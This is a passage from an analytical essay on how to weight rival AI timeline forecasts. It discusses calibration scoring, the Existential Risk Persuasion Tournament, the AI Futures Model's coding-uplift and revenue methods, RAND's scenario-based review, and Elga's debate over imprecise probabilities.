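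One model's unanswered questions can also distort other models' scores. Calibration scores are comparable only if they come from the same number of questions, so Cooke's software adjusts every score to the smallest number of questions any expert answered. It keeps each expert's shares sᵢ and puts the smaller N in the formula. If a third forecaster joined A and B but answered only one question, N would be 1, and A's calibration score would rise from 0.83 to 0.99 and B's from 0.10 to 0.89. B's weight relative to A's would rise from 0.38 to 0.82, because calibration would hardly distinguish them and B's ranges are narrower. An analyst could prevent this by excluding the third forecaster, but that would again penalise a model for its unanswered questions.

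Another difficulty is finding enough separate questions. Cooke's studies commonly use ten, and Colson and Cooke found that the weights were very unstable with only a few. Ten questions about the largest training run in each of the next ten years would count for little more than one, because a model with one constant growth rate would tend to get them all right or all wrong.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

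Seed questions for people are easier to find, and one large project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, has compared near-term accuracy with beliefs about the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were experts in subjects such as AI, climate change or nuclear war, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on short-range questions. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

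The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes the results for the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups badly underestimated AI. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to the actual outcomes on three benchmarks (competition mathematics, multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and reading comprehension) and on the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

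| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Forecasters had made the same mistake before. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best scores on several benchmarks. Their central forecast for MATH in mid-2022 was about 13%, but the actual score was about 50%, a level they had not expected until 2025. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, but they overestimated it on a test of how well image classifiers handle images altered to mislead them. Steinhardt published these results in the summer of 2022, while the tournament was still running.

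The experts' better forecasts seem to be a reason to give them more weight. If the four outcomes were independent, Bayes' rule would multiply the odds in the experts' favor by about 65. But language models improving faster than expected could explain all four. If the outcomes amount to one surprise, the factor is between 2 and 4.

Another of the tournament's questions, whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, shows what this would change. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. Equal weights give 5%, weights of 3 to 1 in favour of the experts give 7%, and weights of 65 to 1 give 8.9%. No choice of weights can raise the average above 9%, even though both groups had just been far too cautious about AI progress. A forecaster who takes that error seriously would raise both forecasts.

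It is less clear that the experts deserve more weight in general, because superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, but the superforecasters were closer on the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. Their median forecast was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, while the actual cost was $7.50.

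The superforecasters' results also test how far weights from past performance carry over. The Good Judgment Project, which won an earlier tournament on current events, had picked them from its thousands of forecasters for their accuracy. Colson and Cooke compare this to giving zero weight to 98% of the project's participants. In 2022, the superforecasters and experts did far better than a sample of the educated public, so some skill probably carried over to new subjects. But despite their past success, the superforecasters were no more accurate than the experts on AI benchmarks.

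Individual superforecasters and experts also failed to beat two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of all the forecasts did much better than the typical individual and may have beaten "no change", but it did not beat trend extrapolation. This is another problem with using seed scores to weight timeline models, because any model could earn a respectable score with a trend line that has nothing to do with the date it predicts.

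### Near-term accuracy and beliefs about 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute checked whether participants who were more accurate on near-term questions had different views about the risk of catastrophes by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Weighting participants by their near-term accuracy would therefore have hardly changed the group's estimates of long-term risk.

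Near-term accuracy could still be useful for judging long-range forecasts despite this result, because nobody yet knows which participants are right about 2100. The most accurate participants could hold the same range of views as everyone else and still include the people with the best reasons. A correlation below about 0.15 would also be indistinguishable from zero, even if all 169 people had answered every question. Luck also strongly affects an accuracy score based on 38 questions, which makes any real relationship look weaker.

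Very few forecasts made decades ahead have resolved. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Philip Tetlock, who led the research that identified superforecasters, and his co-authors scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 over periods of 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also declined faster over time on topics where specialists had no advantage at short range.

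This suggests that a short-range advantage can be evidence about longer forecasts on the same topic. But the spread of nuclear weapons in the first five years and in the next twenty depends on many of the same things, such as which governments want a bomb and can build one. AI benchmark scores in 2025 and the risk of human extinction by 2100 share far fewer causes. Two people could agree about how fast AI will improve and still disagree about whether advanced AI would be dangerous.

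### When a near-term question can separate two models

Near-term accuracy carries over to timeline models only if the near-term quantity depends on the same assumptions that make the models' dates differ. A forecaster can check this by replacing the disputed assumption in one model with the rival's and running it again. A seed question about that quantity can't help choose between the models if the near-term forecast stays the same, but it is a good one if the forecast changes by much more than the measurement error.

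The same question can pass this check for one pair of models and fail it for another.

| Dispute | Reason the dates differ | Does compute growth help? | Does the time horizon help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon or long-horizon anchor | TAI needs 10^31 or 10^38 FLOP | No | No |
| Cotra's inputs or the tournament's | Growth of spending and fall in chip prices | Yes | No |
| Exponential or superexponential curve | Whether doublings get faster | No | Yes, once the curves separate |
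| Lifland's or Jurkovic's threshold | A coder needs a horizon of 10 years or 1.5 months | No | No |

Compute growth is a good seed question for the second dispute, where changing the inputs alone moves the median by about 40 years. It doesn't help with the first, because Cotra's projections don't depend on her compute requirement. Compute trends do "carry genuine predictive signal", as Sarma and colleagues say, but about how much computing power companies will have, while the largest disagreements are often about how much they need.

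Benchmark scores have a similar limitation, since they can't settle a dispute between people who expect the same scores but disagree about how long AI will take to learn real work. AI companies' revenue might be more useful here, since customers pay for work rather than test results. It could also show whether companies will be able to afford the larger training runs that Cotra projected. But a company can earn a lot from AI that helps its customers' staff without replacing any of them, so high revenue would fit both early and late dates.

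The "benchmarks and gaps" model from April 2025 contains a better candidate for a seed question. FutureSearch and Lifland each estimated the gaps between a system that tops the benchmarks and a superhuman coder, and FutureSearch's add up to about 32 months more. The largest part of that difference, about 12 months, comes from their estimates of how long AI systems will take to learn to work without ready-made feedback. An evaluator could measure how long AI systems take to go from matching people on automatically scored tasks to matching them on similar tasks without automatic scoring.

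The result would directly address one reason the two forecasts differ, but it wouldn't justify trusting either forecaster's estimates for the other six gaps. Once the delay is measured, both forecasters can put it into their models, which would remove more than a third of the 32-month difference without anyone changing a weight.

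## The AI Futures Model in 2026 and its weights on three methods

A forecaster who gets several dates from one model also has to weight them. The AI Futures Project's AI Futures Model, which replaced the two models behind AI 2027, now has three methods for estimating when an automated coder will arrive. An automated coder is an AI that could replace a leading company's whole coding staff. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead each weighted the three methods, then adjusted the combined result for things the model leaves out (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Their dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company slowing it down.

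### One simulation, three ways to set its target

The model simulates how effective compute grows as companies add computing power and staff, and as AI takes over more of the research. It then predicts when effective compute will reach the level at which AI can do all of a company's coding. The three methods set that level differently.

The original method extrapolates METR's time horizon as effective compute grows, until the horizon is long enough for an automated coder. Nobody knows how long that is. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required horizon from three years of human work to one. With a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months, that change alone brings the date forward by about 7 months. His median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the same update, which also added newly tested AI systems.

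The second method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the authors extrapolate the uplift minus 1. If that quantity doubles every d months, the wait is

d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)) months

where u is today's uplift and U is the uplift that corresponds to an automated coder. Kokotajlo's median estimates are 2 for u, 20 for U and 5 months for d. These give 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and a date of May 2028. Changing one estimate at a time shows which of them matter.

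| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift needed is 10 | December 2027 |
| Uplift needed is 32 | September 2028 |
| Uplift today is 4 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | April 2030 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |

With the uplift method, the full model gives an earlier median of October 2027, with an 80% interval from November 2026 to May 2031. In this model, the doubling time shrinks as AI approaches full automation, and AI's help with research makes effective compute grow faster.

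The third method extrapolates the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer. AI Futures Project links revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index was rising by about 15 points a year, so revenue was growing about tenfold a year. AI Futures Project expected this growth to slow soon, with median estimates of 5 to 7 times a year. It then guessed how much a company would be earning when it first had an automated coder. If that were 100 times today's revenue, the wait would be 24 months at the historical rate and 31 months at 6 times a year.

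### The weights and what they change

The authors gave uplift the most weight. Its weight in Kokotajlo's forecast was 49.9%, which left about half for time horizons and revenue together. The 49.9% figure comes from the model's website, as quoted by a reader to AI Futures Project.

These weights have little effect on Kokotajlo's date. His final median was November 2027, one month earlier than the weighted mixture's median of about December 2027. The uplift method alone gives October 2027. If the other two methods together have a similar spread, their median must be around February 2028.

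| Weight on uplift | Approximate median |
|---|---|
| 1 | October 2027 |
| 0.75 | November 2027 |
| 0.50 | December 2027 |
| 0.25 | January 2028 |
| 0 | February 2028 |

Going from full trust in uplift to none moves the date by four months. Lowering today's uplift from 2 to 1.2 in the simple calculation moves it by a year. The final forecasts differ by more than a year from one author to another.

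| Author | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

In Epoch AI's review, the weights mattered because the models disagreed. Here the methods mostly agree, and the forecasters who use them do not.

### Whether uplift deserves half the weight

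None of the three methods has a track record of predicting automated coders, so the authors had to weight them on other grounds. They preferred uplift because its threshold is easier to state and its trend should stay closer to exponential, though they granted that time horizons are easier to measure. Revenue is also easy to measure, but it indicates AI's coding ability less directly.

The argument about thresholds is a good one. Kokotajlo had wondered whether an automated coder might need a time horizon of one month or of 100 years, a 1,200-fold range. For uplift, even a fourfold range, from 10 to 40, would be wide. But AI's current uplift is much less certain than its current time horizon.

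| | Time horizon | Coding uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Range for the threshold | 1 month to 100 years | 10 to 40 |
| Effect on the date | 43 months | 11 months |
| Range for today's value | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes | 1.04 to 4 |
| Effect on the date | 15 months | 31 months |

(The calculation uses doubling times of 4.25 months for the horizon and 5 months for uplift. The range for today's horizon is METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5.)

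The ranges for today's values aren't strictly comparable, because one is a statistical interval and the other is a spread of estimates from different sources. Still, the uplift method seems to replace much of the uncertainty about the threshold with uncertainty about the starting point. That is probably an improvement, because better studies could reduce uncertainty about the starting point, whereas nobody can look up the horizon that an automated coder needs.

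Current data on uplift are thin. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An April 2026 survey of Anthropic's employees gave 4. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, privately estimated 1.7 for AI research work as a whole.

The growth rate is based on even less evidence. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The 1.25 was a median among 30 of the heaviest users of the company's coding tool, while the 4 was a geometric mean from a later survey. The AI system in the later survey was also unusually strong for its date, and correcting for that lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo lengthened it again to 5 months, partly because he respects Lifland's and Greenblatt's opinions.

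AI Futures Project argues that employees who exaggerate uplift won't distort the growth rate unless the exaggeration is growing. This is true if they overstate the gain by the same proportion each time. But with only two data points, a small error in the first can change the estimate a lot. If the true starting uplift was 1.5 instead of 1.25, the number of doublings would drop from 3.6 to 2.6.

The threshold is also less clear than it looks. A reader objected to AI Futures Project that a large speed-up needn't mean that AI can work without people. Suppose AI does 95% of the coding instantly and engineers still have to do the remaining 5%. Uplift would be 20, but a company couldn't finish anything without its engineers. AI Futures Project replied that AI is taking over coding gradually, so uplift is a fair guide to how close it is to doing everything. That seems right as long as the last few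 percent aren't much harder than the rest. The full model assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task, which is plausible, but its results depend heavily on that assumption.

Other readers doubted the revenue method most. A company can sell more AI because more customers adopt it, or because of generous financing, without the AI getting any better, and competition could keep revenue low even if AI improves quickly. The authors acknowledge that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers, and they allowed for these factors by intuition when they chose the growth rate. A low weight on revenue therefore seems reasonable, although it would make little difference given the figures above.

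### How much the agreement is worth

Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave nearly the same date. He had guessed the inputs without working out what they implied, and he took the agreement as a reason to be slightly more confident.

It is a weak reason because the methods are not independent. All three use the same simulation of effective compute, so an error in how it treats computing power or research staff would affect every date. All three also use today's uplift as an input. In the versions based on time horizons and revenue, it helps set how coding automation rises with effective compute. A strong new AI system will also usually lengthen the time horizon, speed up engineers and bring in more customers at once.

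The same forecaster also chooses the inputs for each method. Lifland and colleagues say they tried not to look at results when choosing inputs, but admit they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. Lifland did look at the simple uplift model's results before he set his inputs for that method. Lifland's and Halstead's medians are 26 and 14 months later than Kokotajlo's, which suggests that the three trends don't point firmly to one date, though part of the gap comes from adjustments they made afterwards.

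### A weight on "none of these"

Those adjustments are an unusually open attempt at something Epoch AI's mixture left out, the possibility that everything on the list is wrong.

Lifland made the largest adjustment published with both the model's date and the adjusted date. In December 2025, AI Futures Project reported that he had moved his median for an automated coder from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because he thought the model probably contained mistakes nobody had found. He also expected shortages of training data to cause some delay, whereas the model assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms.

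Such an adjustment can be written as a mixture. Suppose the model gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by mid-2032, and that the chance is q if the model is badly wrong. For the median to land in mid-2032, the weight on "badly wrong" has to be

(0.60 − 0.50) / (0.60 − q)

| Chance by mid-2032 if the model is wrong (q) | Weight on "none of these" |
|---|---|
| 0% | 17% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 30% | 33% |
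| 40% | 50% |

The same delay can therefore come from someone who mostly trusts the model or from someone who thinks it has an even chance of being useless. Readers who see only the two medians can't tell which view Lifland holds.

The model gave Halstead a 70% chance that an automated coder would exist by January 2030 and a nearly 90% chance by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. A weight of about one seventh on "none of these" would produce both numbers if that hypothesis implied no chance of an automated coder before 2030 and a 20% chance by 2035. Kokotajlo made no allowance for "none of these" and instead narrowed his distribution slightly.

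Lifland defended his adjustment by pointing to an earlier one. The AI 2027 timelines model had given him December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he chose 2030 and later thought it looked more accurate. No superhuman coder had arrived by then, so he was judging one forecast by a newer forecast from the same group. Even if he was right, this is only one case of an adjustment improving on a model's forecast.

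The mistakes the group has found are better evidence. The bug that titotal's critique uncovered had made the dates too early, and so had the old assumption that software improvements never get harder to find. By August, the group had also found that the model left out the time it takes to retrain AI systems with new algorithms, which made progress after the automated coder too fast. The model had also treated today's progress as the work of people alone, which would have made the automated coder's date too early as AI began to contribute more. All four errors biased the model toward early dates. Simple models tend to leave out steps, and those steps usually take time, so it is reasonable to expect that the next mistake will also have made the dates too early.

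That supports the direction of Lifland's adjustment, but its size is harder to defend. Correcting a mistake removes it, so the delays caused by past corrections overestimate the effect of the mistakes that remain. Lifland accepted this and said that the new model needed a smaller adjustment because the group had tested it better. The December 2025 adjustment was a little smaller relative to the remaining wait, which it lengthened by about a third, whereas choosing 2030 over December 2028 had lengthened it by roughly 40% (taking 2030 to mean mid-2030). The published reasoning gives no basis for choosing a third over a tenth or a half.

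His later forecasts don't settle the matter. By August 2026 his adjusted median was January 2030, earlier than the unadjusted date the model gave him in December. New evidence over those eight months had moved his forecast more than his adjustment for unknown errors had.

### The surprise of November 2026

In November, less than three months after the August update to the model, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's study of Anthropic that AI was making progress there 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of a speedup that large by then at less than 4%.

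The group responded by keeping only the simulated futures in which AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast in November. This is a Bayesian update on the model's inputs, similar to Davidson's update on years without AGI. In these futures, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. A company with such an AI would rather fire all its human researchers than lose it. When the group also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May, the median moved later, because this meant AI's contribution had been growing more slowly than in most of the futures kept in the first step.

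Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Zvi reports that Lifland's median for this milestone went from about 2030 to 2027.

Filtering in this way assumes that the model is right and only its inputs were off. But an observation with a probability below 4% under the model is also evidence against it. Suppose someone had put 15% on "none of these" in August, and the acceleration had a 20% chance under that hypothesis. Bayes' rule would then raise the weight on "none of these" to about 47%. That person should give the filtered date of February 2027 only about half the weight in their forecast, and needs another source for the rest.

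Lifland had moved probability later to allow for unknown errors, but the largest error to appear so far suggested that the model was too slow. Kokotajlo's choice of a 5-month doubling time may be a small example of this. Greenblatt was one of two people whose judgment had persuaded him to use a slower figure than the surveys implied, and Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year.

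The August model may still have been fine and the new estimate wrong. The Chinese news article *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that METR's central estimate of the pace was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and that other assumptions about the difficulty of test questions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. If AI causes 80% of the acceleration, as METR guessed, a pace of 1.9 times gives the 1.7-fold figure, but a pace of 1.1 times gives only 1.08, which would not be surprising. METR's estimate also relies on benchmark scores, which Naam doubts, citing internal data from both Google and OpenAI.

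## RAND's 2026 review and planning without weights

Forecasts that can change this much within three months are hard to plan around. In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues advise policymakers to ask how to prepare for a range of possible futures instead of when AGI will arrive, and not to base plans on any particular date. This approach seems to make weights unnecessary.

### Why the review avoids a date

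Nobody can yet check whether AGI forecasts are well calibrated. Sarma and colleagues add that someone can be well calibrated on short, precise questions and badly calibrated on a vague one about the distant future, and the evidence from seed questions gives little reason to assume that good calibration carries over. They also find no empirical basis for weighting AI researchers' knowledge of the technology against superforecasters' skill at forecasting.

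Sarma and colleagues therefore want planners to treat forecasts as scenarios. Defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without agreeing on its probability, because it is plausible and would have serious consequences. The review groups experts by how they think AI progresses. Some expect larger versions of current systems to reach AGI by the early 2030s, while others think AGI needs new ideas and could take until the 2050s or later. A third group doubts that even very capable AI would change the economy quickly. A planner can test a policy against each view instead of averaging the experts' dates.

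Planning without weights reduces the need for probabilities but doesn't remove it. Calling a scenario plausible already means giving it more than a negligible chance, and an agency with a limited budget still has to decide how much to spend on each one.

Sarma and colleagues disclose that GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 did the primary drafting of the review from the lead researcher's outlines. The human team checked and revised the drafts. These sometimes cited papers that did not exist or overstated the confidence expressed in a source, so every co-author checked every reference. This check should catch an invented paper, but it can miss a real finding that somebody has since corrected. The review still repeats Armstrong and Sotala's faulty result about experts and non-experts, although the argument about calibration doesn't depend on it.

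### Rating the signals

Sarma and colleagues do think that some evidence about timelines is more reliable than the rest.

| Signal | Robustness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Compute trends | High | Computing power is necessary but not sufficient |
| Capital investment | High | Markets can be irrational |
| Forecasts moving earlier | High | Definitions vary and participants may be biased |
| AI still improving predictably with more compute and data | Medium | Current methods might stop working |
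| Specific dates | Low | No track record, and very sensitive to inputs |
| Economic impact | Low | Nobody knows how fast AI will spread |

Turning these ratings into weights would be a mistake, because they measure how consistent and independent each signal is, not how well it predicts a date.

The high rating for forecasts moving earlier is the most doubtful. Sarma and colleagues describe surveys, prediction markets and compute models as independent methods, but the people behind all three watch the same AI releases and often read each other's work. Sarma and colleagues also warn that forecasting communities share social networks and incentives, which can correlate their errors.

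Sarma and colleagues hope that weights can eventually be better justified. They want independent teams to replicate biological anchors and similar models, vary the inputs and search for conditions under which the forecasts fail. titotal's critique of the AI 2027 models shows how useful such a search can be. The review also proposes frequent forecasting tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months ahead. Organisers could use the results to calculate "credibility weights" for longer-range predictions, although how to do so remains an open problem. The public list of each model's assumptions that the review also proposes could help, by letting organisers choose milestones that depend on the same assumptions as the models' dates.

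### Keeping a set of probabilities

A more general reason from philosophy for not choosing weights is that an exact probability can be more precise than the evidence supports. Elga (2010) rejects this view in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, but gives a good example of its appeal. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. The evidence hardly supports a probability of 54% rather than 18% that the next object will be toothpaste. It seems more honest to give a range, such as 10% to 80%.

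Supporters of "imprecise probabilities" represent such an opinion as the set of all probability distributions that the evidence does not exclude. For timelines, each choice of weights produces one member of the set. The eight Epoch AI staff members' weights imply probabilities of TAI by 2050 from 16% to 41%, and someone who can't choose between them can keep the whole range. If the same action is best at every probability in the range, the planner can take it; otherwise, the planner needs a further rule.

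### Looking for robust strategies

Robust decision making is a method for choosing without agreed probabilities. Lempert, Popper and Bankes designed it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003) for "deep uncertainty", where people don't know or can't agree on the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. The analyst generates hundreds to millions of scenarios by computer and runs each candidate strategy through them. Lempert (2015) describes this as mapping assumptions to consequences "without privileging any one set of assumptions".

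A strategy's regret in a scenario is the gap between its result and that of the best available strategy. A robust strategy does reasonably well compared with the alternatives in a wide range of scenarios, even if it is rarely the best. A computer searches for scenarios in which a promising strategy fails, and people use those failures to improve it.

Lempert and colleagues tried the method on sustainable development in the 21st century. They found that no fixed near-term strategy was robust, so they turned to strategies that could adapt to new information. After choosing one, they looked at the futures in which it performed worst and compared its expected regret with that of the best alternative. That comparison requires probabilities, so the method postpones weighting until the analyst knows which scenarios could change the decision.

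Sarma and colleagues apply the same idea less formally. They recommend investments that would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as technical staff in government and the ability to evaluate AI systems. They separate these from policies that make sense only on certain timelines, such as strict safety requirements in the near term. They would tie some other policies to events, such as expanding support for workers once AI visibly affects jobs. But they point out that governments need years to set up retraining programmes and make room in the budget for larger unemployment benefits. Governments would therefore have to start before the jobs disappear, and when to start depends on how soon transformative AI might arrive.

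### Elga's two bets

A planner who picks one action over another acts as if some probabilities were right, even if they state none. Elga argues that a perfectly rational person must have exact probabilities. In his example, someone offers you two bets, one right after the other, and tells you about both in advance. The bets below are his, with the amounts changed to suit a range of 16% to 41%.

| | TAI by 2050 | No TAI by 2050 | Expected gain at 16% | Expected gain at 41% |
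|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $65 | Win $35 | $19 | −$6 |
| Bet B | Win $75 | Lose $25 | −$9 | $16 |
| Both bets | Win $10 | Win $10 | $10 | $10 |

Each bet looks bad at one end of the range, so someone with imprecise probabilities might refuse A and then B, giving up a guaranteed $10. Nobody with an exact probability would refuse both, because A is worth taking below 35% and B is worth taking above 25%.

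A government could make the same mistake by refusing to prepare for early AI because the low estimates could be right, while also refusing to fund long-term programmes because the high estimates could be right.

Elga considers several rules that would prevent this and rejects them all. Using the midpoint of the range, here 28.5%, brings back the kind of exact number the range was meant to avoid. Another rule narrows the range after each choice, so that refusing A makes a person more confident that TAI will come by 2050, but refusing a bet is not evidence about AI. A person could also refuse A and plan to accept B. Elga objects that B has the same payoffs whether or not the person was offered A, so someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat B differently in the two cases.

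The argument fails against one rule, as Elga conceded in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). Under this rule, people choose the option whose lowest expected gain is highest. A person who follows it and thinks ahead will see that if they accept A, they will accept B too, for a certain $10. If they refuse A, they will also refuse B, which on its own has an expected loss of $9 at the low end, and end up with nothing. They therefore accept both. The drawback is that people who follow the rule must sometimes pay to avoid relevant information.

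Others reject the argument itself. *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) replies that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong, and that people with imprecise probabilities can still choose reasonably. *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* (Chandler) also disputes the argument, and notes that exact probabilities represent agnosticism badly. *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence* (Roberts, 2013) treats an imprecise probability as vague, much as the word "tall" is. One could then say that refusing both bets is definitely wrong, because it is wrong at every probability in the range, although there is no definite answer about which bet to take.

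This dispute matters less to planners than it might seem. Elga allows that two people with the same evidence might rationally hold different exact probabilities. Respondent 3 could assign 41% and Respondent 5 16%, and both would meet his standard. His argument is a reason to make consistent choices, but it doesn't help planners choose the weights.

### When the weights change the decision

Suppose a government could pay 10 units for a programme that would prevent a loss of 100 if TAI arrived by 2050, and would otherwise be useless. The programme is worth its cost if the probability of TAI by 2050 is above 10%. The table compares it with two more expensive programmes, each of which would prevent a separate loss of 100.

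| Cost | Worth paying above | Net gain at 16% | Net gain at 41% | Staff whose weights favor it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 6 | 31 | 8 of 8 |
| 30 | 30% | −14 | 11 | 3 of 8 |
| 50 | 50% | −34 | −9 | 0 of 8 |

The choice between the eight sets of weights affects only the programme that costs 30. If the other four models keep their average proportions, that programme becomes worthwhile when the weight on biological anchors passes about 0.53. The planner needs only a reason to think the weight should be above or below that figure, but the staff's individual weights range from well below it to well above it.

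Choosing a cautious rule instead of weights doesn't avoid the problem, because the rule then settles the decision as the weights would have. A planner who wants to minimise the largest possible regret would reject the programme, since paying could turn out 14 worse than not paying, while not paying could turn out only 11 worse than paying. In a yes-or-no choice like this, that rule always gives the same answer as using the midpoint of the range. A planner who wants to minimise the worst expected loss would accept the programme, because paying costs 30 and the expected loss from not paying could be 41. This is the same as acting as if the probability were 41%.

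Which forecasts a planner includes can matter even when the weights don't. All five of Epoch AI's models put the probability of TAI by 2030 between 1% and 8%, so no weighting of them would justify a programme that is worthwhile only if that probability is above 10%. But Samotsvety's January 2023 forecast gave about 28%, according to Sarma and colleagues. A planner who looked only at the models would have confidently rejected the programme without considering whether to trust Samotsvety, even though the decision depended on it.

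The costs are uncertain too. Sarma and colleagues warn that people easily underestimate the harm of acting too early, because nobody can count the innovations that premature regulation prevented. If the programme that seemed to cost 10 really cost 30, the weights would matter after all.

Even when the threshold falls inside the range, a planner can sometimes pay for a cheap first stage now and decide on the rest when there is better evidence. The planner needs to settle the weights only if the decision can't be divided or delayed in this way. How much effort the weights deserve then depends on how much a mistake would cost. Paying 30 for the programme wastes one unit on average if the right probability is 29%, and 14 if it is 16%. Finding out whether Respondent 3 or Respondent 5 is closer to the truth is therefore worth a lot of effort, but choosing between a weight of 0.50 and 0.55 is worth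 very little.
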